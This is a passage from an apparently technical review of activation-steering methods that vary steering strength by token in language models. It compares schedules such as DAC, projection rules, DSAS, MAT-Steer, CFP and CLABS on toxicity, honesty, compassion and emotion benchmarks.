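Suppose δ lowers the English word's logit by 1, leaves the numeral's unchanged and raises the Italian word's by 1. At the start of the answer, p is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). If the Italian word is correct, μ* is (0.7 + 0.9)/2, or 0.8. Once the answer is in Italian and p is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), μ* falls to 0.15. If the English word were correct at the start, for example because the answer had to quote an English title, μ* would be −0.2, and the best push would be away from Italian.

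DAC would miss that last case because it has no information about which token is correct. That information is also missing when a model writes a new answer, so Hu and colleagues can compute μ* only on examples with known answers. They average it over a calibration set to get one constant for each task. In the example, averaging 0.8 and 0.15 gives 0.475, which is too weak for the opening and more than three times the best value for the later token.

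The constant still helped when Hu and colleagues applied it to models adapted with four lightweight fine-tuning methods. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the average score usually rose, for example from 45.5% to 50.3% for one version of Qwen 2.5 7B. It fell in one of the twelve cases, from 36.8% to 35.7%. Gains on written answers were mostly around one percentage point, and the average on eight sets of commonsense questions rose by 0.6 to 1.8 points. These results support adding δ with a calibrated constant, but they do not show how much more a strength that varied by token would have helped.

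*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the steering along the answer, but finds it by trial and error. At each position, the method adds a separate vector u_t to the hidden state just before the matrix that produces the logits. The vectors start at zero and are adjusted over several rounds. In each round, the model writes several complete answers to the prompt, and a reward model or a set of software tests scores them. The method then adjusts the vectors to make the better answers more likely, with a penalty that keeps the predictions close to the original ones.

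For a small push, the penalty is close to the KL divergence:

KL ≈ ½ × (variance of the logit changes under the unsteered prediction)

This is why a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. A long vector that raises all logits equally changes no probabilities, while a short one that separates the two leading tokens can change them a lot. The approximation gets worse as the push grows. For the trial push in the first row of the worked example, it gives 0.83 nats instead of 1.17.

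Entesari and colleagues tested several penalties on 100 open-ended prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model. They summed the KL divergence over all positions in the unsteered model's answers. Best-of-256 picks the highest-scoring of 256 unsteered answers, and the steering methods also generate 256 answers.

| Method | Reward | Total KL |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-256, no steering | 8.89 | – |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
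| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 0.9 |
| Penalty on a direct estimate of KL | 8.49 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on the variance of logit changes | 9.60 | 47.5 |

The variance penalty gave a higher reward than no penalty, with less than a third of the KL divergence. Penalising the vectors' length kept the predictions close to the original but lost the gain in reward. Across seven combinations of model and task, the method had the highest average reward in five and tied with unsteered sampling in a sixth. On the open-ended prompts, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that reward model.

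These vectors vary by position but don't respond to the answer as the model writes it, so after the last round, position 12 has the same vector whatever the first eleven words are. Each vector can also point in a different direction, so the results don't isolate the effect of changing strength along a single direction. Each new prompt needs its own search, with 256 complete answers for the smaller models and 1,024 for the larger ones. Of the methods here that use KL divergence, only DAC is shown to recompute the strength from the current prediction at every token.

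## Strength set by how far a token already lies along the concept direction

DAC uses the model's predictions to estimate how much steering is needed, so it has to run the model again at every step. It takes less compute to set the strength from the projection of the token's hidden state onto the steering direction, ρ_t = h_t · v, which a schedule can calculate with one dot product.

### Raising the projection to a target

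Suppose every token should have a projection of at least m. Since a strength of α_t raises the projection by α_t, a token below m needs m − ρ_t, and a token at or above m needs nothing:

α_t = max(0, m − ρ_t)

With a target of m = 4, the rule adds 3, 0.5 and 0 to tokens at 1, 3.5 and 6. A constant strength of 3 would also bring the first token to 4, but it would push the second past the target to 6.5 and the third, which is already past it, to 9. The rule applies 3.5 units of steering in total, and the constant applies 9. A constant with the same total as the rule, about 1.17 per token, would leave the first token at 2.17, below the target.

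Herbster and colleagues test two variants of this rule. They train a logistic regression classifier to separate a model's honest responses from its dishonest ones, and another to separate compassionate responses from dismissive ones. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the direction v. Its bias gives a boundary m, the projection at which it considers the two classes equally likely. Both variants leave tokens at or above m alone and differ in what they add below it:

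- Steer-to-Target-Projection adds s − ρ_t, which takes every such token to the same target s.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection adds 2a(m − ρ_t). If a = 1, the token ends as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Setting s = m in the first variant, or a = ½ in the second, gives the simple rule. The table shows where the three example tokens end up under each rule, with the boundary at 4.

| Rule | Token at 1 | Token at 3.5 | Token at 6 |
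|---|---|---|---|
| Constant strength of 3 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Simple rule | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Target projection, s = 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Mirror projection, a = 1 | 7 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Mirror projection, a = 4 | 25 | 7.5 | 6 |

The target variant has a jump at the boundary. With s = 10, it pushes a token at 3.99 by 6.01 and leaves a token at 4.01 unchanged. The mirror variant has no jump, but the token that started furthest below the boundary ends furthest above it.

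In the experiments, both variants pushed tokens well past the boundary. Herbster and colleagues set s to a number of standard deviations above the average projection of the aligned responses, and the best settings were 36 for honesty and 24 for compassion. These numbers are less extreme than they sound, because the standard deviation comes from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. The best values of a were 3 and 4. Since the pushes are this large, the methods reduce the total amount of steering by skipping tokens.

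### Coherence compared with a fixed coefficient

The tests used Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B with system prompts that told the model to misbehave. For honesty, the prompt gave the model a role, described a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions about the mistake. For compassion, people with emotional problems wrote to a model instructed to be dismissive. Without steering, the models scored 20 to 31 out of 100 on honesty and compassion under these prompts, and 81 to 94 under prompts for good behavior.

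Each cell below gives the trait score and then the coherence score at the best setting for that method.

| Model, trait and steered tokens | Constant | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty, all tokens | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion, all tokens | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty, all tokens | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion, all tokens | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |
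| Llama, honesty, generated tokens | 38 / 91 | 42 / 89 | 42 / 91 |
| Llama, compassion, generated tokens | 62 / 93 | 62 / 94 | 62 / 94 |
| Qwen, honesty, generated tokens | 45 / 91 | 47 / 92 | 39 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion, generated tokens | 60 / 93 | 58 / 94 | 58 / 95 |

The projection rules gave clearly better coherence in only one row, compassion in Llama with all tokens steered, where they also produced less compassion. In Qwen, the constant scored much higher on honesty at about the same coherence. Coherence scores were similar partly because the selection rule excluded any setting below 90% of the well-behaved score.

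The three methods perform almost the same when steering covers only the generated tokens, which is the case most relevant to changing the strength during decoding. Most of the extra honesty in the upper rows came from steering the prompt, which Herbster and colleagues think weakens the malicious instruction before the answer begins.

The projection rules did better than constant steering when the strength was too high. Under constant steering towards compassion, raising the coefficient to 4 or more lengthened Llama's answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000, while answers under the other two methods were no longer than the well-behaved model's. In ten-turn conversations about emotional problems, the share of repeated 4-grams within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under constant steering but stayed stable under the mirror variant. The main evidence for these rules is therefore that they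 tolerate a poorly chosen strength and remain stable in long conversations.

### Setting an angle instead

A projection depends on the length of a state as well as its direction. A projection of 4 is large for a state of length 10 but small for one of length 100. Since each layer normalises a state before processing it, the cosine of the angle between the state and v, ρ_t / ‖h_t‖, may be a better measure of alignment.

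COAST, which Zhu and Zhu tried as an alternative to adding a vector, sets this cosine to a target c and keeps the state's length. To see what that involves, split the state into a part along v and a part at right angles to it, and let u be the unit vector along the second part. The simplest formula with both properties is

h_t' = ‖h_t‖ (c v + √(1 − c²) u)

A state of length 10 with a projection of 1 onto the concept direction has a cosine of 0.1. Setting the cosine to 0.4 raises the projection to 4 and shrinks the perpendicular part from 9.95 to 9.17, so the length stays at 10. The additive rule with m = 4 would also raise the projection to 4 but leave the perpendicular part at 9.95, so the length would grow to 10.72 and the cosine would be 0.37.

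Keeping the state's length fixed shrinks everything else in the state as the concept component grows. This simple formula leaves out COAST's protection of other features, and it lowers the cosine of any token that is already above c. To leave those tokens unchanged, a schedule needs the same condition as before, applied to the cosine instead of the projection.

### A classifier that scales the push

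A trained classifier can replace the projection as the measure of alignment. If p_t is its estimate of the probability that a token already shows the behaviour, the simplest rule is α_t = c(1 − p_t). With c = 3, a token at 10% gets a push of 2.7 and a token at 90% gets 0.3. Unlike the projection rule, this rule limits the push to c, however far a token lies below the boundary. Adaptive Activation Steering (ACT), which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024 to make answers more truthful, follows the same idea and pushes harder the less truthful an activation appears.

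Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), from researchers at Apple and the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, turns this into an addition to other steering methods. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train one logistic classifier per layer to recognise unwanted text, such as toxic sentences. For each token, the classifier's output g_t, between 0 and 1, blends the original state with the steered one:

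h_t' = (1 − g_t) h_t + g_t T(h_t)

T can be any steering method. If T adds λv, the blend is the same as steering with strength α_t = g_t λ. A token that the classifier gives a 5% probability of being toxic is steered at a twentieth of the full strength, so λ can be high without much effect on ordinary text.

Training uses three sets of 32 sentences each. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set contains text that steering should leave alone. The classifier learns to tell source from control, while the source and target sets determine how to steer. A layer's state has far more entries than there are sentences, so the classifier could separate the source and control sets by chance. To reduce that risk, DSAS first projects the states onto the five directions in which they vary most.

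The classifier is trained on sentence averages but applied to single tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues average because nobody has labelled the individual tokens, and a toxic sentence may begin with harmless words. This mismatch can be useful because it can concentrate steering on the tokens that raise a sentence's score. The classifier's score, before the sigmoid function turns it into a probability, is linear in the state, so the score of an average state is the average of the token scores. Suppose four tokens of a sentence score −3 and the fifth scores 7. The average is −1, which gives the sentence a probability of 27%. The first four tokens each get 5% and the last gets 99.9%, so the last token gets most of the steering.

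But averaging can also hide errors. If a kind of word always scores high for reasons unrelated to toxicity, the other words in each training sentence can offset its score, so training does little to correct the error. At run time, words of that kind are steered strongly wherever they appear. The classifier was well calibrated on separate toxicity data, but without token labels, that result cannot directly show whether the classifier is right about each word.

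The toxicity tests used prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Another classifier scored the completions, and the table gives the average toxicity in percent. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues considered only strengths that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model, and chose the one that gave the least toxicity.

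| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| The same with DSAS | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
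| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

Adding DSAS to a steering method lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons with that method alone. This is good evidence for a variable strength, because both methods had the same limit on damage and each used its best strength. On Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, adding DSAS to Contrastive Activation Addition cut toxicity by almost a third, with MMLU accuracy at 73.0% (74.2% unsteered).

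The last three rows are other methods that adapt to the input. MERA resembles the projection rule above because its push is proportional to a state's distance from a classifier's boundary. On all three models, MERA beat constant ITI, which steers in a similar way, but ITI with DSAS beat MERA. CAST uses cosine similarity to decide whether to steer, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation of the state that depends on the input. On Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST did better than two of the three combinations with DSAS.

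The perplexity limit is a narrower check here than in most of the experiments so far, because it applies to 20,000 Wikipedia sentences that a good classifier should leave almost unsteered. This makes it a weak check on the fluency of the completions that DSAS does steer. A demonstration with bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxicity shows the difference between the two kinds of text. Constant steering turned a fairy tale about an old man and his sons into talk of computer code, while DSAS kept the story going even at twice the global strength. But on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, one DSAS version suppressed the bananas by switching to nonsense about numbers and text files.

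### Several attributes at once

Answers that should be both unbiased and helpful may need two directions, and the tokens that call for one need not call for the other. MAT-Steer, the method in Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, therefore gives each attribute k its own direction v_k and its own weight at each token:

h_t' = h_t + Σ g_{t,k} v_k, where g_{t,k} = σ(w_k · h_t + b_k)

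The sigmoid function σ keeps each weight, which the paper calls a gate, between 0 and 1. The method then rescales the state to its original length. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", "harmed" should get a large weight for bias, and "the" should get almost no weight for either attribute.

MAT-Steer learns the directions and weights together. One part of the training objective moves the steered states of undesirable answers towards the states of desirable ones. Three penalties limit the side effects:

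- Weights on states from desirable answers should be near zero.
- Weights on states from undesirable answers should be few, so training steers a token only if that improves the match enough.
- The directions for different attributes should be at right angles, so that one doesn't cancel another.

The first two penalties make the steering selective, and each improved the score on TruthfulQA. Unsteered Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.9%. Training for the match alone raised this to 53.8%, adding only the first penalty gave 55.5%, and adding only the second gave 56.7%. The full method reached 61.9%.

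Nguyen and colleagues also tried to test whether choosing the right tokens matters more than steering fewer of them. They report TruthfulQA scores of 54.4% for steering random tokens, 58.1% for steering all tokens equally and 61.9% for MAT-Steer. The table is labeled Llama 3.1 8B, but its unsteered score, 54.1%, matches the one they report elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B, while its MAT-Steer score matches the one for Llama. The rows apparently come from two different models, so the comparison can't show which matters more. In the paper's main results for Qwen, MAT-Steer scored 64.4% and ITI, which steers uniformly, scored 58.1%, but those two methods also use different directions.

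At inference, MAT-Steer edits the tokens of the question, so the strength varies across the prompt instead of across decoding steps. The formula could also be applied to generated tokens, but these results don't show how well that would work.

### Strengths learned from a prompt

All the methods so far start from an idea of which tokens need steering. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) instead measure how an instruction in the prompt affects each token and train a schedule to imitate that effect.

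In one experiment, a model first answered with an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. The same answer was then run through the model without the instruction, and the two sets of hidden states were subtracted. The difference at each token shows how far the instruction moved its hidden state. These differences varied widely, with large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas constant steering would shift every token by the same amount. The largest shifts came at sentence markers and at branching points, where the answer could become more or less sycophantic.

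Heyman and Vandeputte conclude that rules for equalising the projection do not match how prompting works. Such rules also push some tokens harder than others, but they aim for the same final projection everywhere, and an instruction does not produce that. Their own schedule is

α_t = c · max(0, w · h_t + b)

where training sets v, w and b so that the steered states match those produced by the instruction. The vector w need not resemble v. The schedule can therefore learn to push hard at a full stop and not at all at an adjective, whatever their projections. It can also reach exactly zero, which a sigmoid cannot.

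This schedule was compared with a constant-strength one trained for the same goal. The traits tested were evil, sycophancy and making up facts. Each score measures how strongly the trait appeared when steering was just strong enough to lower coherence to 80 out of 100.

| Steering | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant | 79.3 | 89.0 | 71.6 |
| One layer, learned strengths | 91.1 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
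| All layers, constant | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| All layers, learned strengths | 98.6 | 99.2 | 96.8 |

The learned strengths added 10 to 12 points when steering one layer but made almost no difference when steering all layers, where scores were already close to 100 and had little room to improve. At the higher coherence that prompting achieves, using learned strengths on all layers lowered the score by 3 points on one model, raised it by 5 on another and made no difference on the third.

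One explanation is that the model redistributes a constant push. Right after constant steering at a single layer, the states were further from the prompted ones than with no steering. In later layers they moved closer, and the shifts began to show the uneven pattern that prompting produces. Later layers apparently undo part of the push where it does not fit, so constant steering may do less damage than the size of its pushes suggests.

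Heyman and Vandeputte also compare learned strengths with an earlier projection rule by Stolfo and colleagues, which steers each token to the average projection of the positive examples. On formatting instructions, the projection rule raised the share of correct answers in four models from 7–12% to 20–39%. Learned strengths at one layer raised it to 55–66% with similar coherence, but only when they were trained to make correctly formatted answers more likely. When they were trained to copy the prompted states instead, they did about as well as the projection rule in three of the four models, so the training goal may explain much of the gap. A constant strength trained to make correctly formatted answers more likely stayed below 20%, though its fixed coefficient was not tuned.

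### When a low projection is not a need for steering

The projection rules assume that a token with low alignment needs steering, which is doubtful for text unrelated to the behaviour. If dishonest responses average 2 and honest ones average 6, a boundary of 4 separates them well. But a token in a physics question might lie at 3.9, and the rule would steer it even though the question isn't dishonest. The classifier's training data contained no neutral text, so which side of the boundary such text falls on is arbitrary.

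This happened in the honesty experiments on Llama. Tokens from ordinary test questions tended to lie near or below the boundary, so the target variant steered them. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 82.2% to 65.8%, a bigger loss than the 13 points under constant steering, even though the method is meant to leave tokens unchanged when they don't need steering. The mirror variant lost only about 3 points. The formulas suggest this is because it pushes tokens just below the boundary much less. With a boundary at 4, a target of 10 and a = 4, the target variant pushes a token at 3.9 by 6.1, and the mirror variant pushes it by 0.8. Under compassion steering, where the problem did not arise in the same way, the target variant lost 4 points and the mirror variant almost none.

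One remedy is to include neutral text in training. DSAS does this with its control set, so its classifier compares toxic sentences with ordinary ones instead of with an opposite extreme. The control set matters most when the wanted behaviour is narrow, such as refusing, because most harmless text looks nothing like a refusal and a rule based on distance from refusals would steer nearly all of it. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues also trained a version in which the classifier and the steering map learn together. Without a penalty for changing the control text, the learned strengths were close to the maximum for every token, which amounts to constant steering. The examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour did not by themselves discourage strong steering.

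Exempting tokens because they carry little meaning would also be a mistake. A full stop is neither sycophantic nor honest, yet the effects of instructions at sentence markers were among the largest. The state at a full stop produces the first word of the next sentence, just as the state at "It" determined whether "is" or "was" came next in the grammar experiments by Klerings and colleagues. The important property of such a token is which continuations are still open, and its projection onto v measures that only indirectly. On/off gates triggered by alignment, such as CFP and CLABS, have the same problem.

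## Steering only some tokens under a budget

A gate sets the strength at each token to α_t = m_t α, where the switch m_t is 0 or 1. Two gates with the same direction, strength α and budget p steer the same number of tokens and differ only in which tokens they steer. Comparing such gates avoids a problem in the comparisons of decay with constant steering, where decay did less harm but also steered less.

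For the same total strength, a gate that steers only some tokens starts at a disadvantage against weaker, constant steering of every token. Under the quadratic penalty in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering half the tokens at a small strength α reduces quality twice as much as steering all of them at α/2. The gate can make up for this if it selects the tokens where steering has the most effect, or if some tokens change only when steered strongly.

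### A coin flip per token

The simplest gate ignores the text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, this gate makes a separate random choice at each token and steers with probability p. A second gate makes one random choice per answer and steers either all of the first 32 or 64 tokens or none.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested both gates on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models away from toxicity on toxic prompts, and towards fear or sadness on neutral prompts. A classifier scored the models' continuations, which were at most 128 tokens long. At every budget, the steering strength was the one that worked best under constant steering.

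On Llama, steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from constant steering. Fear and sadness needed more steering, and steering a random 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the gain in these emotions. Random steering also did better than a carefully written prompt in five of the six combinations of model and target, though for sadness in Llama this took about 70% of the tokens.

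On Gemma, steering 11% of the tokens lowered the toxicity score by 0.122, or 46% of the reduction from steering 87% of them. For fear, steering the same share gave only 5% of the gain. This may be because changing a few words can be enough to turn a continuation away from toxicity, whereas fear has to be built up from neutral text.

The window gate steers far fewer tokens than you would expect from p, because its window covers only part of the answer. The table therefore compares Gemma results at similar shares of steered tokens.

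| Gate | Tokens steered | Toxicity reduction | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin per token, p = 0.3 | 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Window of 32, p = 0.9 | 27% | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| Window of 64, p = 0.5 | 26% | 0.108 | 0.092 |
| Coin per token, p = 0.5 | 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Window of 64, p = 0.9 | 53% | 0.232 | 0.135 |

Neither gate is better in every case. The third row has a low toxicity reduction because half of the answers got no steering. The window gate's average effect is p times the effect of steering the window in every answer, so dividing by p estimates that effect. For the 32-token window, the estimate is a toxicity reduction of about 0.20 to 0.26 and a gain in fear of about 0.08 to 0.12. Steering 87% of the tokens at random gave a toxicity reduction of 0.263 and a gain in fear of 0.251. So steering only the opening of every answer would probably achieve most of the toxicity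 reduction but less than half of the gain in fear. This fits the mixed results of Prefix Steering and first-step steering, which also depended on the behaviour.

Perplexity and repetition in Gemma rose steadily with the share of steered tokens. The classifier scores do not reflect this loss of quality. Given the prompt "Keep in mind this", the unsteered model (Gemma or Llama) generated text about programming. It generated a story about bear attacks under constant steering, and a rambling post about catching Covid under the random gate at p = 0.5. The classifier gave both steered texts a 98% probability of fear.

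Eshraghi and colleagues also searched for the strength that produced the most fear at each budget while preserving fluency. In both models, the best strength tended to rise as the gate steered fewer tokens. Tests that keep the strength fixed may therefore understate how well a sparse gate can work. They also do not show whether steering every token at a lower strength would work as well as the gate.

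### Steering the least aligned tokens

A random gate uses part of its budget on tokens that already show the behaviour. *Right Token, Right Time*, a later paper by the same lead authors, introduces two gates that choose tokens by their alignment instead. The first, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), takes the token's projection onto v, reverses the sign if the aim is to suppress the behaviour, and steers the token if the result is at or below a threshold τ. With alignments of 1, 3.5 and 6 and a threshold of 2, it steers only the first token. Unlike the projection rules, CFP steers every selected token at full strength.

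Eshraghi and colleagues set the budget through the threshold τ, running each gate on 100 held-out examples and adjusting τ until the gate steered the intended share of tokens. Steering had to be on during this calibration, because steering one token changes the alignment of later ones. The budget is an average, so an answer that stays far from the target can receive much more steering than one that starts close to it. On the prompts used to measure behaviour, every gate's actual share was within 0.04 of the intended share.

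CFP keeps no record of earlier tokens, so it treats a brief dip in an otherwise aligned passage the same as a dip that follows ten tokens of drift.

### A memory of recent misalignment

Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS) adds a memory that fades. It first converts the alignment into ŝ_t, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The error e_t is the distance by which ŝ_t falls short of a target of 0.75. The software then updates the memory and computes the probability of steering:

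e_t = 0.75 − ŝ_t

ē_t = 0.8 ē_{t−1} + 0.2 e_t

p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2 ē_t, limited to the range from 0 to 1

A coin with probability p_t decides whether to steer, and calibration adjusts p_0 to meet the budget.

If the memory starts at zero, one error of 1 raises it to 0.2. If the next token has no error, the memory falls to 0.16. Five errors of 1 in a row, starting from zero, raise it to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67. A run of errors therefore raises the chance of steering more than a single error does.

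The memory has a modest effect on the gate, because the formula multiplies it by 0.2 again. Through the memory, a single error of 1 adds 4 percentage points to the probability of steering, and five in a row add 13. The current error can directly add as many as 100 points. Suppose p_0 is −0.4 and a token has average alignment, so its error is 0.75. The chance of steering is 38% if the memory was empty before this token, and 50% after a long run of equal errors. With these settings, CLABS is mostly a softer version of CFP.

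Because steering changes the alignment that the gate responds to, the loop could oscillate. A theorem in *Right Token, Right Time* rules this out under a linear model, in which the next token's alignment depends on the current alignment, a fixed gain if the gate steers, and random noise. If the gains are small enough, the average error settles at a steady value and its variance stays bounded. The memory shrinks the remaining error but does not remove it. The theorem assumes that p_t stays strictly between 0 and 1, which seems doubtful in practice. A one-standard-deviation change in alignment is enough to take p_t from 0 to 1, so if alignments followed a normal distribution, p_t would be at one of its limits for roughly 60% of tokens or more. The theorem does not predict which gate works best in the experiments, because it compares controllers with the same p_0, while the experiments recalibrate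 p_0 for each setting.

### What the informed gates gained

The experiments again used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, with toxicity, fear and sadness as targets. Eshraghi and colleagues averaged the results over three random seeds and used the same direction, layer and strength for every gate. CFP and CLABS produced the largest behavioural shifts in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest budgets, their shifts were two to three times that of the random gate. With about half the tokens steered, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the emotion shift from constant steering. The gates performed similarly at large budgets, where they steer nearly the same tokens.

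In a separate test in Gemma, most of CLABS's gain over a random gate came from the current token's alignment, and the memory added less. At half budget and with answers of at most 64 tokens, a random gate with a constant steering probability lowered the toxicity score by 0.12. CLABS without its memory lowered it by 0.21, and full CLABS by 0.24, with standard deviations of 0.02.

To measure quality, the models followed 200 instructions from AlpacaEval. These are the results for Gemma steered away from toxicity at half budget:

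| Steering | Perplexity | Rep-3 | Distinct-2 | Win rate, GPT-5 mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 50 (parity) | 50 (parity) |
| Constant | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 | 43.2 | 44.9 |
| Random gate | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 50.1 | 52.3 |
| CFP | 24.5 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 57.1 | 56.4 |
| CLABS | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 56.2 | 55.6 |

CLABS had slightly better fluency, and CFP had slightly higher win rates. Both judges preferred the two methods' answers to the unsteered ones, and the same happened with Llama. The reason for this preference is unclear, since the steering direction is unrelated to helpfulness and the judges were instructed not to reward safety or tone.

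CFP and CLABS may have steered fewer tokens than the random gate on AlpacaEval, which would make their output look more fluent by comparison. The calibration used toxicity prompts, but most answers to ordinary instructions are not toxic. If the thresholds carried over unchanged, CFP and CLABS may have steered fewer than half of the tokens, while the random gate would still have steered half.

This objection applies less to the results for fear, because ordinary answers contain little fear and the gates should therefore have many tokens to steer. The table shows perplexity for Gemma steered towards fear. The unsteered model scores 23.0, and constant steering raises this to 48.6.

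| Gate | 20% budget | 50% budget | 80% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.4 | 33.1 | 44.8 |
| CFP | 24.3 | 27.1 | 32.4 |
| CLABS | 23.6 | 25.4 | 29.8 |

With CFP, steering the least aligned 80% of tokens raised perplexity by 9.4. Steering the remaining 20% too, which is constant steering, raised it by another 16.2. The random gate also left 20% of tokens alone, but its perplexity was nearly that of constant steering. So the choice of tokens matters, and steering the most aligned ones seems to account for much of the increase in perplexity. The other three combinations tested on AlpacaEval show the same pattern, and together these results are some of the best evidence that over-steering is real.

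Fluent text can still answer the instruction badly. The CFP and CLABS gates reduced this harm from emotional steering but did not remove it. For fear in Gemma at half budget, CFP's win rate was about 47% with either judge. CLABS scored 44.6% with one judge and 46.2% with the other, while constant steering scored 38.4% and 39.6%. For sadness in Llama, CFP and CLABS scored between 47% and 48%.

The emotion classifier may score text that names an emotion as highly as text that expresses it. In one example, both CFP and CLABS were asked to continue "Let's be friends!!" with fear, and both produced text beginning "I'm not a big fan of the word 'fear'".

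### The corrections that every method shares

Both papers by Eshraghi and colleagues apply three corrections to every method, including constant steering. The corrections restore the state's length, keep its projection between 0 and 40, and lower the probability of tokens that have already appeared. In a test on Gemma in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, they cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by a factor of about three. They therefore matter at least as much for fluency as the choice of gate, and the results may not carry over to methods without them.

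Because the projection is limited, the gates also do not all move the states equally far, even at the same budget. Fear steering in Gemma uses a strength of 30. Ignoring the restored length, a token with a projection of 5 moves to 35, but one at 25 moves only 15, to the upper limit of 40. CFP picks tokens with low projections, so more of each push takes effect. Toxicity steering uses a strength of −35, so the lower limit of 0 matters instead. Tokens at 30 and 5 both move to 0. Taken literally, the rule would even move a token at −5 up to 0, slightly towards toxicity. CFP's advantage may therefore come partly from moving the states further in total and partly from avoiding tokens that the corrections handle badly.

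The two papers are also not independent because they share their lead authors, models, data sources and corrections. A replication by another group, without the limit on the projection, would show how much of the advantage comes from choosing the right tokens.

### Steering where the model is uncertain

Another possible signal is the model's uncertainty about the next token. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measure it by the entropy of the prediction P:

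entropy = −Σ P(x) ln P(x)

Entropy is zero when the model is certain and high when many tokens are about equally likely. The method steers only when entropy exceeds a threshold, on the theory that this is when an answer can go in different directions. The best threshold was usually near 1.0, which is equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

The method changes token probabilities, not hidden states. When the language model is uncertain about the next token, a separate value model estimates how good the answer is likely to be after each of the leading candidates. The method multiplies each candidate's probability by e^(βV), where V is that estimate and β sets the strength, then rescales the results. For example, if two candidates each have a probability of 50% and their values are 2 and 1, then with β = 1 the first candidate's probability rises to 73%.

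Hu, Zhang and colleagues compared entropy with random choice, position in the answer and how far back the model's attention reaches as ways to choose which tokens to steer. Entropy worked best on both harmful requests and ordinary instructions. Steering only the opening of the answer was competitive on harmful requests at low budgets, but it did worse on ordinary instructions. The best results usually came from steering 20% to 80% of the tokens. Raising β could hurt results when the method steered every token, but sparse steering tolerated higher values, much as the best strength rose for the random gate. The reward model that scored the answers belongs to the same series as the one that supplied the training signal. A check with GPT-4o on some of the settings showed similar trends.

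The tokens a model is most uncertain about are not always the ones that need steering. In the worked example for DAC, the English word has a probability of 98% at the start of an answer, and the entropy is only 0.11. Once the answer is in Italian, the Italian word has a probability of 80%, and the entropy is 0.64. An entropy gate would favour the second token, although it is the first that needs steering. Hu, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low-entropy tokens can have large effects later.

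*Right Token, Right Time* includes two gates based on this idea, one that opens when entropy is high and one that opens when it rises. The gates keep only the full method's signal for choosing which tokens to steer. At those tokens they add the usual steering vector, without the value model that the full method uses to judge which candidate is better.

The simplified gates also act one step late. Steering happens partway through the layers, before the model has computed its next prediction, so the gate has to use the entropy of the previous prediction. Suppose the model gives nearly equal probabilities to "is" and "was". The full method can change that choice, but the simplified gate detects the uncertainty only after the model has picked a word, and then steers the choice of the next word.

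Even so, the high-entropy gate did better than random on quality. In the toxicity test on Gemma at half budget, its perplexity was 28.1 and its win rate was 54.0% with both judges. At a budget of 20%, GPT-5 mini preferred answers steered with this gate to unsteered ones 58.6% of the time, the highest rate in that test, but the gate's behavioural shift was among the weakest. These results count against entropy as a signal for a single-pass gate on hidden states, but not against the full method.

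### Going back to fix the start

All of these gates leave earlier tokens in place, even if the answer has already gone wrong. *Steering When Necessary* (Cheng, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can delete some of those tokens. After each token, classifiers on 24 attention heads estimate the probability that the answer has departed from the desired behaviour. If the estimate passes a threshold, the method removes the last ten tokens and regenerates them with steering on.

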